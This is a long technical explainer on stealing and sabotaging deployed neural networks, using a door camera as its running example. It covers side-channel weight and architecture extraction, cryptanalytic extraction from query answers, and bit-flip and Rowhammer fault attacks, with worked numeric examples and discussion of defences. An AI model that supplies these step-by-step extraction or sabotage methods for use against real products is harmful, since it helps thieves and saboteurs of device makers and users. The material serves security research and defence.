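*TPUXtract* (2024) describes the Edge TPU attack by Aysu's group. Earlier attacks relied on a model trained in advance to recognise layers, which failed on networks it hadn't been trained on. This attack builds its reference recordings as it runs. The group tested it on MobileNet V3, Inception V3 and ResNet-50, all full-size image classifiers. The 99.91% accuracy is for recovering settings such as the number of filters in each layer, not the weights, although NC State describes the result as recreating a stolen model.

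ModelSpy, which Xiao, Feng and colleagues presented in February 2026, infers the types and settings of a model's layers from across a room, but doesn't recover its weights. Memory accesses slightly change the strength of the radio waves that a graphics processor gives off, and each type of layer accesses memory differently. According to Popular Science, the researchers tested five desktop Nvidia cards with an antenna and receiver that fit in a backpack. Up close, the attack matched 97.6% of the points in the signal to the right type of layer and estimated the layers' settings with 94.2% accuracy. At five metres these figures fell to 86.7% and 81.7%, and the researchers put the limit at about six metres. Walls of glass, wood or concrete made little difference.

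Small error rates matter in a deep network. If an attacker identified each layer's settings correctly 94.2% of the time, independently of the other layers, they would have about a 5% chance of getting all 50 layers of a network right. At 99.91%, the chance would be about 96%. A partly wrong architecture may still help an attacker build a similar model, but it's a poor basis for recovering weights.

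### Memory traffic and shared caches

An attacker can also learn the architecture by watching which memory addresses the device uses. In *Neural Network Model Extraction Attacks in Edge Devices by Hearing Architectural Hints*, Hu, Liang and colleagues (2019) assumed that the attacker can watch the connections between an Nvidia graphics processor, its memory and the main processor. Their attack used only the addresses, the amount of data and the timing, which remain visible even when the data is encrypted.

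One layer can appear as dozens of separate operations, and the researchers misidentified about 30% of these when they examined each one alone. They reduced the errors with a method from speech recognition that uses the surrounding words to interpret an unclear one. Neighbouring layers give similar clues because some sequences of layers are far more common than others. The door camera's external memory exposes it to a similar attack.

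Cache attacks need no probe because a malicious program can carry them out. A processor's cache is a small, fast memory that several programs share. The malicious program times its own memory accesses to find out which parts of the cache another program has used, and can infer from this which calculations that program ran. *Securing Deep Learning Hardware* (2026), a survey from the University of Tehran, cites 2025 work that used cache attacks to recover the text that language models process.

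### Testing candidate weights

An attacker can test all 256 possible values of an 8-bit weight. In correlation analysis, the attacker feeds the device known inputs and records its power use or emissions as it multiplies each input by the secret weight. For each candidate weight, the attacker works out how many ones every product would contain. The right candidate should give predictions *h* that rise and fall with the measurements *m*. The correlation coefficient measures how closely they do:

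$$\rho = \frac{\sum (h-\bar h)(m-\bar m)}{\sqrt{\sum (h-\bar h)^2 \sum (m-\bar m)^2}}$$

Suppose the secret weight is 35, the signed 8-bit form of the door camera's weight of 0.3172. Multiplying it by an input of 5 gives 175, or 10101111 in binary, which has six ones. The table compares four candidate weights with five invented measurements.

| Input | Ones if the weight is 35 | If 70 | If 36 | If 33 | Measured signal |
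|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4.3 |
| 5 | 6 | 6 | 4 | 4 | 5.8 |
| 11 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 6 | 2.9 |
| 13 | 6 | 6 | 5 | 6 | 6.2 |
| 15 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 8 | 3.8 |
| **Correlation** | **0.99** | **0.99** | **0.65** | **−0.37** | |

The measurements rule out 36 and 33 but can't distinguish 35 from 70, because doubling a binary number adds a zero at the end and leaves the number of ones unchanged. For the same reason, an attacker can't tell 3 from 6 with any positive input. An input of 5, for example, gives the products 15 (1111) and 30 (11110), which both have four ones.

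The additions that follow help to settle this. A chip calculates a unit's sum in steps, adding each product to a running total:

$$s_j = s_{j-1} + w_j x_j$$

Suppose the running total is 1. Adding 15 gives 16 (10000), which has one 1 bit, while adding 30 gives 31 (11111), which has five. So an attacker who knows the total so far can tell a weight of 3 from a weight of 6. However, doubling every weight in a filter also doubles every total, so the attacker still can't tell the filter from one with doubled weights. The size limit usually resolves this ambiguity, because signed 8-bit weights can't exceed 127 and quantisation normally spreads a layer's weights over the whole range, so doubling the largest weights would push them past the limit.

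Working in steps also keeps the search small. A 3×3 filter with one input channel has nine weights. Guessing all nine together would require testing 256⁹, or about 5 × 10²¹, combinations, while guessing them one at a time takes only 9 × 256 = 2,304 tests.

### From a simple microcontroller to a graphics processor

Batina and colleagues recovered 32-bit weights from small, fully connected networks on the ATmega328P. They opened the chip's packaging to bring a probe closer, and each weight took about 1,000 recordings. They aimed for accuracy to two decimal places and recovered one weight of 0.89 as 0.890625. They also demonstrated the method on an Arm Cortex-M3, a 32-bit microcontroller with a noisier signal.

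In 2023, Gongye and colleagues attacked a commercial accelerator with an encrypted design, running on an FPGA. According to Horváth and colleagues' review, they recovered the accelerator's structure, the network's layers and filter sizes, and its 8-bit weights. The attack required carefully chosen inputs. It is closer to the door camera's situation than *CSI Neural Network* is, because the accelerator performs many operations at once.

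*BarraCUDA* (Horvath, Chmielewski and colleagues, 2023) extended the method to two of Nvidia's Jetson computers. The attackers already knew the architecture of their target, EfficientNet-B0, an image classifier with millions of weights. They removed each computer's heatsink and found that a probe near the capacitors in the power supply picked up a usable signal.

On the Jetson Nano, which ran the network with 16-bit weights, the researchers report recovering 9,564 values from the first two layers. This took up to 20 million recordings, collected over ten days. (*Securing Deep Learning Hardware* gives about 15 million.) On the newer Orin Nano, with 8-bit weights, they recovered 316 values from the first layer. Each weight needed 300,000 recordings on average and at most 3 million, and collecting the recordings took one day.

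The 8-bit version was harder to attack beyond the first layer, even though each weight has fewer possible values. One instruction on the Orin Nano multiplies four inputs by four weights and adds the products to the total at once, so an attacker has to guess four weights together from 256⁴, or about 4.3 billion, combinations. The first layer in the test avoided this problem because it took pictures with a single channel, such as greyscale. With colour pictures, which have three channels, the instruction would have combined three weights.

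An attacker can reduce the mixing by choosing inputs that are zero in all but one channel. The researchers made this work on a separate network with one fully connected layer of 512 units. In deeper layers, the attacker has to find pictures that produce zeros in the right places. The function *f* makes this easier because it turns every negative sum into zero, but the researchers haven't shown that an attacker can do it in practice.

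Extracting one weight from the recordings took about five minutes on the Orin Nano. At that rate, extracting the door camera's five million weights would take one machine about 48 years, or 1,000 machines about 17 days, even if every weight were as easy to extract as those in the first layer. The BarraCUDA team consider a full extraction beyond their resources but within reach of a well-funded company or government. A competitor would probably find it cheaper to collect and label its own pictures of couriers.

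### What the attackers were given

Horváth and colleagues criticise the assumptions behind these attacks. Researchers usually give the attacker an unprotected target, a second identical device to practise on, the network's architecture and the exact inputs. Many demonstrate the method on one 3×3 filter and then claim it would work on a whole network.

It is reasonable to assume that an attacker can get a second device if the product is sold in shops. Assuming that the attacker knows the model's inputs is harder to justify for a camera, because pointing it at a printed picture doesn't reveal the exact pixel values, which vary with the lighting and the sensor's noise. The attacker would have to record the data from the image sensor or replace the sensor with their own electronics. A competitor with a laboratory could do either, but tests on a development board don't include this extra work.

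Errors are a more serious problem because the attacker must use the weights recovered from the first layer to calculate the inputs needed to test weights in the second. Horváth and colleagues estimate that each value in MobileNet's second layer depends on 27 weights. If those weights have independent errors with variance σ², the combined error has a variance of about 27σ², so it is typically √27, or about 5.2, times as large as the error in one weight. The error can keep growing in later layers.

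Researchers simulated imperfect weight extraction by adding random errors to the weights of trained classifiers. On a standard set of small colour photographs, MobileNet needed a correlation of at least 0.9994 between the copied and original weights to keep its accuracy above 77.8%. The researchers put the best extraction accuracy at 99.75%, which they considered too low. DenseNet-121, which has more layers, kept its accuracy above 80% with a correlation of 0.997, so depth alone doesn't determine how fragile a copy is.

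This argument is stronger for weights with decimal places than for 8-bit integers. An attacker either identifies an integer exactly, which adds no error, or gets it wrong. A correlation of 0.9994 also doesn't mean that 99.94% of the weights are right, so the comparison with 99.75% is only rough. A wrong weight in one layer should weaken the correlations in the next, so the attacker would have a reason to go back and check. An attacker with some labelled pictures can also train an imperfect copy further.

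Later work answers some of the objections. *TPUXtract* shows that an attacker doesn't need to know the architecture of a network running on a commercial accelerator. *BarraCUDA*, whose 16-bit results were already in the review, attacks more than a toy network and extends to a second layer on a parallel chip. But neither recovers all the weights of a full-size classifier. An attacker who can't get every weight from measurements might still combine the measurements with mathematical analysis of the model's outputs.

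### Recovering what the user showed the device

The same leakage can reveal a user's private inputs. The attacker usually knows the weights and tests candidate pixel values. The main difficulty is that the attacker can't average many recordings to remove the noise, because a camera never takes exactly the same picture twice. Batina and colleagues nevertheless recovered inputs from a single recording of a network they knew.

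An attacker may need only partial information. Horváth and colleagues trained a model to identify handwritten digits from the emissions of a network running on an AMD-Xilinx FPGA board. The attack required no knowledge of the network's architecture or weights, and it identified the right digit 88.6% of the time. *Real-world Edge Neural Network Implementations Leak Private Interactions Through Physical Side Channel* (Liu, van Hoek and colleagues, 2025) developed this idea into an attack called ScaAR, which recovered the category of the user's input on the same type of board and on a Raspberry Pi 3, a small, cheap computer. On a Raspberry Pi 5 running a language model, the emissions revealed how many tokens (words or parts of words) the model produced, and different tokens gave distinguishable signals.

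Accelerators made for neural networks leak inputs too. In *Leaking at the Edge*, Pankner, Gnad and colleagues describe an electromagnetic attack that recovers inputs from Google's Edge TPU. They are concerned about devices that process biometric or medical data. The threat is less convincing for a door camera, because someone who could leave a probe beside it could also watch who comes to the door.

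| Attack | Device | Architecture | Weights | User's input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Batina and colleagues | ATmega328P and Cortex-M3 microcontrollers | Yes | Yes, approximately, for small networks | Yes, if the attacker knows the network |
| Gongye and colleagues | Commercial accelerator on an FPGA | Yes | Yes, 8-bit | No |
| BarraCUDA | Jetson Nano and Orin Nano | Known in advance | Two layers on the Nano, one on the Orin Nano | No |
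| *TPUXtract* | Google Edge TPU | Yes | No | No |
| ModelSpy | Five desktop Nvidia cards | Yes, with some errors | No | No |
| ScaAR | FPGA board and Raspberry Pi 3 | Not needed | No | Category only |

### Splitting weights into random shares

Suppose a chip masks a weight of 35 using numbers from 0 to 255, which wrap round to 0 after 255. It draws a random number, say 200, as the first share. The second share is 91, because 200 + 91 = 291, which wraps round to 35. The chip draws new shares for every inference, so each share on its own is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 255 and reveals nothing about the weight.

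Multiplying by a known input is easy, because the chip can process the shares separately. With an input of 3, the first share gives 600, which wraps round to 88, and the second gives 273, which wraps round to 17. Adding them gives 105, the same as 3 × 35. (A real circuit would use a larger range so that the totals fit.)

The function *f* is much harder to mask because it depends on the sign of a unit's total, which neither share contains. Suppose the total is −20, which the chip stores as 236, split into shares of 200 and 36. The correct result is zero. If the chip applied *f* to each share separately, it would read 200 as −56 and replace it with zero but leave 36 unchanged, so the result would be 36.

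A masked circuit therefore has to find the sign without ever putting the shares together. The sign depends on the digits carried from one bit to the next when the shares are added, and calculating a carry involves AND operations, which give 1 only if both inputs are 1. If each input is split into two shares, one AND becomes four, because each share of the first input has to meet each share of the second:

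$$(a_1 \oplus a_2)(b_1 \oplus b_2) = a_1b_1 \oplus a_1b_2 \oplus a_2b_1 \oplus a_2b_2$$

The symbol ⊕ means adding two bits and ignoring any carry. The circuit also needs a fresh random bit so that combining the four results doesn't reveal the secret. The circuit repeats this for every bit of every total, which helps explain why masking multiplied the area-delay product of Dubey and colleagues' circuit by about five.

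According to Horváth and colleagues, this line of work protects networks whose weights are single bits. The door camera's 8-bit network would also need masked multiplications. After the first layer, both the weights and the activations have to stay secret, and if each is split into two shares, one multiplication becomes four. The overhead could therefore be higher than Dubey and colleagues measured.

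Masking with two shares doesn't remove all leakage. A one-bit secret of 0 is split into the shares 0 and 0 or 1 and 1, and a secret of 1 into 0 and 1 or 1 and 0. The average number of ones is 1 in both cases, so ordinary correlation analysis doesn't reveal the secret. But a secret of 0 produces either no ones or two, while a secret of 1 produces exactly one. An attacker can therefore tell them apart by measuring how much the signal varies, although this usually takes many more recordings.

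A faulty design can leak after fewer measurements. The less resource-intensive version of Dubey and colleagues' circuit showed a leak after 270,000 measurements, fewer than the BarraCUDA team needed to recover an average 8-bit weight. The devices are different, but a competitor could collect that many measurements in hours or days. In 2021, Méndez Real and Salvador knew of no attack on a neural network with side-channel protection, so the lack of published successes was weak evidence that the protections worked.

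### Shuffling, noise and shielding

Lower-overhead defences make the attacker collect more recordings. Adding noise gives limited protection. The number of recordings needed rises with the square of the noise, so doubling the noise extends a one-day attack to four days.

Shuffling does the multiplications in a random order each time. If a filter has nine weights, each weight comes up at the expected moment in only one recording in nine. The correlation falls to a ninth, so the attacker needs 9² = 81 times as many recordings, or about 24 million instead of 300,000. An attacker who adds up the signal from all nine moments always captures the weight, but also captures the noise from all nine, so the correlation falls to a third and 2.7 million recordings are enough. BarraCUDA collected more than that on the Jetson Nano in ten days. Shuffling offers more protection when the chip leaks only running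 totals, because the attacker no longer knows which products each total contains.

The same team suggest a defence that needs little extra computation. The Jetson starts each running total at zero and adds the unit's constant *b* at the end. If it started from *b* instead, the attacker would have to guess the constant and the first weight together. With 16-bit numbers, this raises the number of combinations from about 65,000 to 4.3 billion. The defence doesn't work in the 8-bit version, because the constant is stored as a 32-bit floating-point number and the running total is an integer.

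Different measures protect the architecture. In *NNReArch*, Luo, Duan and colleagues (2022) propose changing how the software schedules each layer's calculations, so that the emissions are harder to match to the layer's settings. They designed this for the open-source Versatile Tensor Accelerator. Fake memory accesses can also help, but they would drain a battery-powered camera faster.

Metal shielding can weaken emissions before they reach an antenna across the room, but someone who owns the device can open it and remove the shield. Nvidia acknowledged the BarraCUDA findings and advised its customers to follow its guidelines on preventing physical access. A factory can do this by keeping its Jetson computers in a locked cabinet, but a company that sells door cameras can't control who has physical access to them after they are sold.

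## Can a model be copied from its answers alone?

Anyone who owns the door camera can show it pictures and note whether it reports a resident, a courier or a stranger, even if nobody can read or measure its weights. A competitor can use those answers as labels to train a substitute, a separate network that does the same job with different weights. Other attacks calculate the original weights from the answers, but none of those described below has recovered the weights of an 8-bit classifier as large as the door camera's.

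The two kinds of copy need different tests. Task accuracy is the share of pictures that the copy labels correctly. Fidelity is the share on which it gives the same answer as the original, including the original's mistakes. If both networks label 90% of pictures correctly but make their mistakes on different pictures, they agree on only 80%. Such a copy would suit the competitor, who needs accuracy, but not the intruder, who needs fidelity.

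### Solving a linear model

The simplest case is logistic regression, which multiplies each of *d* inputs by a weight, adds a constant β and turns the sum into a probability:

$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(w\cdot x+\beta)}} \qquad\text{so}\qquad \ln\frac{p}{1-p} = w\cdot x+\beta$$

Each answer gives one linear equation. The model has *d* + 1 unknowns, so *d* + 1 queries are enough if none of the equations follows from the others. Suppose a model with two inputs returns 0.622 for the query (0, 0), 0.924 for (1, 0) and 0.378 for (0, 1). The log-odds of these answers are 0.5, 2.5 and −0.5, so β is 0.5 and the weights are 2 and −1.

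In *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016) used this method to copy models they had trained on Amazon's machine-learning service. Copying one model took 650 queries and 70 seconds, another took 1,485 queries and 149 seconds, and both copies matched the originals on every input tested. When a service returned only the label, their other attacks still produced copies that matched the original on more than 99% of possible inputs for several kinds of model, but needed up to 100 times as many queries.

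### Training a substitute

A network with hidden layers doesn't reduce to one set of linear equations, but an attacker can still train a substitute on its answers. *Extraction of Complex DNN Models* (2019) describes the best-known method, Knockoff Nets. The attacker sends the victim model pictures from ImageNet, records the probability it gives each category, and trains a publicly available network to give the same probabilities. The attacker doesn't need the victim model's training pictures, its architecture or the meaning of its categories.

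Training usually reduces the cross-entropy between the victim's probabilities *p* and the substitute's *q*, added up over the categories *k*:

$$-\sum_k p_k \ln q_k$$

If the door camera returned 0.70 for resident, 0.25 for courier and 0.05 for stranger, the substitute would also learn that this resident looks a little like a courier, which it couldn't learn from the label alone.

According to *Efficient Defense Against Model Stealing Attacks on Convolutional Neural Networks* (2023), Knockoff Nets needs thousands of queries, whereas methods that generate their own artificial images need millions. *Privacy Inference Attacks and Defenses in Cloud-based Deep Neural Network* (2021) cites a follow-up study in which Knockoff Nets worked even when the copy and the original had different architectures, provided that both started from pre-trained networks.

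A choice between three labels carries at most 1.58 bits of information, so 50,000 labels carry at most about 10 KB, while the door camera's weights take up 5 MB. By this rough calculation, most of the information in the substitute has to come from its earlier training and from the pictures themselves.

Quantising a model doesn't prevent an attacker from copying it through its answers. *How Vulnerable Are Edge LLMs?* (2026) treats a quantised language model's answers as the full-precision answers plus a small error, and argues that an attacker who chooses queries well can still learn much of the model's behaviour. The same reasoning applies to an image classifier that remains accurate after quantisation.

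### Finding where a unit switches on

An attacker can recover the actual weights by exploiting the sharp corner in ReLU, the function that replaces negative sums with zero. Between corners the whole network is linear, so its output changes at a steady rate with the input. That rate jumps when a unit switches on or off. Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov (2020), in *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models*, search for these switching points and measure the jumps.

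Suppose one hidden unit contributes this to the output:

$$0.5 \times \max(0,\; 2x_1 + 4x_2 - 6)$$

The unit switches at the input (1, 1). The output's slope there jumps by 1 along *x*₁ and by 2 along *x*₂, so the unit's weights are in the ratio 1 to 2. The sum must be zero at the switching point, which makes the constant −3 on the same scale. The attacker has (1, 2, −3) instead of (2, 4, −6), but a larger weight in the next layer makes up the difference. After recovering every unit in the first layer, the attacker can calculate that layer's output and move on to the second.

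The jump doesn't show which side of the switching point is "on". The weights (−1, −2, 3) would produce the same jump, and the rest of the network could account for the remaining difference in slope. In deeper layers, Carlini and his co-authors had to try every combination of signs, or 2²⁵⁶ for a layer of 256 units. Their largest target had 100,480 parameters (weights and constants) but only one hidden layer. Copying it took about 3 million queries and less than an hour.

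Canales-Martínez, Chavez-Saab and colleagues (2023), in *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models*, found a faster way to determine the signs. They change the input slightly, in a direction that affects the chosen unit much more than the others. The change reaches the output if the unit is on, but ReLU blocks it if the unit is off. They compare the effects of opposite changes at about 200 points per unit where the unit switches between on and off. On a network with eight hidden layers and 1.2 million weights, this method found all 2,048 signs in 32 minutes on a 256-core computer. They tested only this step, treating each unit's weights as already known apart from the sign.

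Both attacks need precise scores from a network that computes with 64-bit numbers. The attacker must also know the architecture and be able to feed the network any numbers. *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Networks Without Known Architecture Assumption* (2026) sets out to remove the need to know the architecture.

### When the device returns only a label

A door camera may report only a label, such as "courier", without a score whose slope an attacker could measure. The attacker can still find the decision boundary, where the label changes, by taking two pictures with different labels and repeatedly halving the distance between them. The boundary bends where a hidden unit switches on or off and is flat elsewhere. Carlini, Chávez-Saab and colleagues (2024), in *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Deep Neural Networks in the Hard-Label Setting*, recover the model's weights from these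 bends.

They report extracting 935,370 parameters from a network with four hidden layers, but they took several shortcuts. They calculated the boundary's direction from the model's own weights, assumed that all earlier layers had already been extracted perfectly, and left out the time needed to work out which bends belonged to the same unit, which they expected to be weeks. Chen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Algebraic Cryptanalytic Extraction on Hard-Label Neural Networks*, estimated that this last step would take about 94 years on their computer for the first layer alone. Their own method took 6.4 hours, though it too used inside information to find the bends in that network.

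Extraction also gets harder as networks get deeper. Ito, Miura and Todo (2025), in *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?*, trained networks with 20 layers and found units that almost never switch off. The number of queries needed to observe one switching off grows exponentially with depth, and missing even one such unit introduces errors into every later layer. They propose inferring such a unit's weights from its effect on the next layer.

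In September 2026 the same team published *End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery*, which describes what they believe is the first complete label-only attack on trained deep networks using only queries. The networks they attacked had four or six hidden layers of only 16 units each. The copies agreed with the originals on more than 98% of 100,000 inputs, but those inputs were random noise, so the result is weaker evidence of agreement on real pictures.

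Chen and colleagues also attacked a convolutional network, LeNet-5, using only the labels it returned. They recovered its two convolutional layers, which have 2,550 weights, with about 2.1 billion queries. An earlier attack that used the raw scores had needed about 164 million. Their target answered tens of thousands of queries a second, but the attack would take more than six years on a door camera that answered ten a second.

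### Adding a probe to the queries

An attacker with a probe can detect a unit switching inside the chip instead of inferring it from the answers. Coqueret, Sentieys and colleagues (2024) did this on an STM32F767ZI microcontroller in *A Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Extraction of Non-Fully Connected Deep Neural Networks*. They used side-channel measurements to see what happens at each ReLU, which let them split the network at those points and solve each linear part separately. The attack can therefore handle pooling layers, which combine neighbouring values, and the specialised convolutions used in networks for phones.

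The copy of a fully connected network with 1.7 million parameters had a fidelity of 93.2%, and the copy of a shortened MobileNetV1 reached 88.4%. Adversarial inputs prepared with those copies fooled the originals about 96% of the time. The attack doesn't depend on the form of the answer, so hiding the scores wouldn't stop it.

| Attack | Attacker sees | Target | Precision | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
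| Carlini and colleagues, 2020 | Exact score | 1 hidden layer, 100,480 parameters | 64-bit | All parameters |
| Canales-Martínez and colleagues | Exact scores | 8 hidden layers, 1.2 million weights | 64-bit | Signs only |
| Carlini and colleagues, 2024 | Labels, plus help from inside the model | 4 hidden layers, 935,370 parameters | 64-bit | All parameters, one layer at a time |
| Ito and colleagues, 2026 | Labels | 4 or 6 hidden layers of 16 units | High-precision floating point | Over 98% agreement on random inputs |
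| Chen and colleagues | Labels | LeNet-5 | Floating point | Both convolutional layers |
| Coqueret and colleagues | Labels and side channel | 1.7 million parameters; shortened MobileNetV1 | 32-bit and 64-bit | 93.2% and 88.4% fidelity |

### Why 8-bit networks are harder to solve

None of the attacks in the table used an 8-bit target. Coqueret and colleagues compared eight earlier attacks, and the only two tested on 8-bit data relied on hardware faults.

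Low precision interferes with the method itself. An attacker who halves the distance to the decision boundary forty times gets within a trillionth of the original distance, but a pixel has only 256 levels, so it can't be halved further after eight steps. Inside the network, rounding turns smooth slopes into small jumps, each of which can look like a unit switching. However, an attacker who recovers a weight to within half a quantisation step can round it to exactly the right integer, so a method designed for quantised networks might need less precision than these methods do.

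Copying a model from its labels also takes a minimum number of queries. Five million 8-bit weights contain up to 40 million bits, so at 1.58 bits per label it would take about 25 million labels to determine them all. The true minimum is somewhat lower because trained weights aren't evenly spread. At ten queries a second, 25 million queries would take about a month, but current attacks are far less efficient. Chen and colleagues used about 800,000 queries per weight.

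For now, a competitor who wants the door camera's exact weights would do better to look for them in the flash memory or the update file. With queries alone, the competitor could realistically build only a substitute model.

### Defences with no server watching

A server can enforce a query limit, but a device has to store the count where its owner can't reset it. If the count is in external flash, the owner can save the flash contents, use up the allowed queries and write the old contents back.

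Even a reliable query limit stops only some attacks. A door camera needs 36,500 queries a year. A limit set at that number would be too low for the 2020 attack by Carlini and colleagues, which used about 65,000 queries on a network with 210 parameters, but an attacker could still train a substitute model that needs only a few thousand.

Detecting unusual queries is even harder. Exact attacks send long runs of nearly identical inputs, but a camera pointed at the same porch all day does too. Substitute training uses varied, natural pictures that are hard to tell apart from ordinary inputs. If the detector raises an alarm, an offline camera cannot report it, and locking itself could shut out the residents.

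Rounding the scores hides the tiny differences that exact attacks measure. But *Breaking TraintoDefend via Adaptive Neuron Clustering in Cryptanalytic Model Extraction* (2026) points out that label-only attacks already exist, so limiting precision doesn't prevent extraction in general. Returning only the top few scores doesn't help much either. For networks that use PReLU, a variant of ReLU, *Delving into Cryptanalytic Extraction of PReLU Neural Networks* (2025) found that the number of scores returned made no significant difference to the attack's complexity.

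A maker could add random noise to the scores, but an attacker who repeats a query 100 times and averages the answers reduces the noise to a tenth. Adding the same noise every time a given picture is submitted prevents this. However, the label must still be right for the camera to be useful, and the attacker can train on labels alone. If that takes 100 times as many queries, an attack that needed 10,000 queries would need a million, which would take about 28 hours at ten queries a second.

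TraintoDefend instead trains the model so that different units have similar weights, which makes an attacker confuse them. According to the 2026 paper, it was the only defence that researchers still believed effective against exact extraction. The paper's attack defeats it by sorting the measurements into groups more carefully.

### What a perfect TEE leaves exposed

Secure inference, which uses cryptography to run a model without revealing it, is meant to hide everything except what the answers reveal. Carlini and colleagues pointed out in 2020 that designers of these systems often assume the answers reveal very little. Similarly, a thief could use a model's answers to train a substitute even if the TEE protecting the model worked perfectly.

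The value of that substitute depends on what the competitor lacks. The camera supplies labels but not pictures. If the competitor already has 20,000 doorstep photographs and can pay someone five cents to label each one, stealing the labels saves $1,000. The saving would be far greater for a medical device whose labels come from specialists, so its maker should worry about copying through the answers even if nobody can extract the weights. The maker can limit what an attacker learns from each answer by reporting only what the user needs, but the attacker will still learn something from any answer that is useful to the user.

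## Can hardware faults control what a model outputs?

An attacker can also change a model's output by causing the hardware to make calculation errors. Researchers have used such faults to lower networks' accuracy to the level of random guessing and to make a network choose the same category every time. They have also made a model give an answer of their choice after tampering with it before installation. The physical attacks on microcontrollers were mostly tested in a laboratory on small networks running on development boards, whereas a real attacker would have to target a device installed on someone else's property, such as a camera.

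### What a fault changes

A chip needs a steady supply voltage and a regular clock signal, which sets when its circuits start the next step. An attacker can cut the voltage for a moment (a voltage glitch) or send a clock pulse too early (a clock glitch). Either can keep a circuit from finishing its work in time, which can make the processor skip an instruction or save a wrong number. An electromagnetic pulse from a small coil near the chip can cause the same errors in one area of the chip, without any wiring. A laser is more precise, but the attacker usually has to open the chip's packaging first.

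Rowhammer needs only a program running on the device. Phones and larger computers keep working data in DRAM, a type of memory that stores each bit as an electric charge. Accessing one row of memory cells many thousands of times makes neighbouring rows lose charge faster, and a few of their bits can change before the memory refreshes them. The door camera runs only its maker's software, so Rowhammer is more of a danger to phones and edge GPUs.

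How long a fault's effect lasts depends on where the fault occurs. A skipped instruction or a wrong activation usually affects one inference. A changed weight in working memory affects every inference until the device reloads the model, and a changed weight in flash persists after a restart.

### One bit in one weight

Chips usually store a signed 8-bit weight in two's complement, where the top bit counts as −128 and the others count as positive numbers:

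$$w = -128\,b_7 + 64\,b_6 + 32\,b_5 + 16\,b_4 + 8\,b_3 + 4\,b_2 + 2\,b_1 + b_0$$

The weight 5 is stored as 00000101. If a fault changes the top bit to 1, the weight becomes −128 + 4 + 1 = −123. In the door camera's layer with a step size of 0.005, this lowers the real weight by 128 × 0.005 = 0.64, about half the layer's whole range. Changing the lowest bit instead turns 5 into 4, which lowers the real weight by only 0.005.

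The same kind of error can do far more damage to a 32-bit floating-point number, because some of its bits set the exponent. *Terminal Brain Damage* (Hong, Frigo et al., 2019) gives the example of 0.15625. Changing its highest exponent bit turns it into about 5 × 10³⁷, while changing a less significant bit turns it into 0.15625828.

Researchers simulated bit flips in the weights of 19 image classifiers. In most of these networks, between 40% and 50% of the weights contained a bit that could reduce accuracy by more than a tenth if flipped alone. Every network had at least one weight where a single flip removed more than 90% of its accuracy. If half the weights contain one harmful bit out of 32, a random flip has a 1 in 64 chance of doing serious damage, and 64 random flips have nearly a two-in-three chance of including at least one that does.

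Quantisation limits the harm a flipped bit can do because it keeps an 8-bit weight within a small range. In tests on handwritten digits, it cut the share of vulnerable weights from about 50% to between 1% and 2%. An attacker who wants to seriously damage a quantised network with a few flips has to choose which bits to flip.

### How an attacker chooses the bits

Rakin, He and Fan (2019), in *Bit-Flip Attack*, choose bits with the gradient, the same calculation that attackers use to find adversarial inputs. Here it shows how the network's error *L* responds to a change in each stored bit instead of each pixel. For a weight *w* measured in integer steps, the formula above gives

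$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial b_7} = -128\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial w}, \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial b_i} = 2^i\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial w} \quad \text{for } i < 7$$

Suppose the weight is 5 and raising it by one step would reduce the error by 0.002. The top bit's gradient is then −128 × −0.002 = 0.256, so changing that bit from 0 to 1 should increase the error by about 0.256. Changing the lowest bit from 1 to 0 should increase it by only 0.002. Changing the second-highest bit from 0 to 1 would raise the weight and reduce the error, so the attacker doesn't flip it.

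These estimates are rough, because a gradient describes the effect of small changes and flipping the top bit is a large one. The method therefore tests the most promising bit in each layer by flipping it, measuring the network's actual error and restoring the bit. It then reapplies only the flip that did the most damage and repeats the search on the damaged network.

In simulation, 13 chosen bit flips reduced an 8-bit ResNet-18 from 69.8% accuracy on ImageNet to 0.1%, the same as guessing. Flipping 100 of the network's 93 million bits at random lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point, because most bits are either low-order bits or belong to weights that hardly affect the answer. Storing the weights in fewer bits didn't help much. A smaller network, ResNet-20, needed between 7 and 17 flips with 8-bit weights and between 7 and 12 with 4-bit weights.

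This attacker must know the weights and have a small sample of pictures (256 for ImageNet). The pictures don't need labels, because the search uses the undamaged network's outputs instead. A door camera's owner could easily supply suitable pictures but would have to extract the model first to get the weights.

### Rowhammer in real memory

Simulated attacks can flip any bit, but real memory has weak cells in only a few places. *DeepHammer* (2020) therefore searched only among bits that could be flipped in the attacker's memory. It used Rowhammer to attack quantised networks and had to flip several bits precisely; extra flips sometimes reduced the damage. The attacker had to know the weights and be able to read the model's file.

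Abumandour, Ramichetty and colleagues (2026), in *Bit-Flip Attacks on Quantized Neural Networks without Knowledge of Model Parameters*, found that each unit's constant *b* is an easier target. Even when a network stores its weights as 8-bit integers, it usually stores this constant as a 32-bit integer, because it is added to a running total that can grow large. Flipping one high bit can change the constant by more than a billion steps. In a convolutional layer, the device adds the constant at every position in the image, so the error affects every position.

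The CoarseHammer attack can use a flip in any bit of these constants. The attacker needs to know the model's architecture but not its weights. In simulations that placed every flip in these constants, up to 32 flips reduced each of six image and sound classifiers to guessing in at least 89.8% of runs. Up to 64 flips spread across all the stored bits left median accuracy almost unchanged for five of the six classifiers.

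Suitable memory is also much easier to find when the attacker doesn't need to flip one particular bit. Suppose an attacker has examined 1 GB of memory, or 262,144 pages, in which one bit in 100 million is weak. If the attack needs a weak bit at one exact position on a page, the chance of finding one is about 0.26%. If any of 1,000 positions will do, the chance rises to about 93%.

Abumandour and colleagues then ran the attack on an Intel desktop computer whose memory had standard Rowhammer protection. The median attack reduced ResNet-18's accuracy from 95.9% to 9.3% and ResNet-50's from 96.1% to 21.6%. Four language models small enough for a phone fell to chance (25%) on a four-option multiple-choice test. This is strong evidence that keeping a model's weights secret doesn't prevent sabotage, although the attacker had to run a program on the same processor, and the experiment didn't use a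 phone or an embedded board. The attacker also can't choose which wrong answer the model gives.

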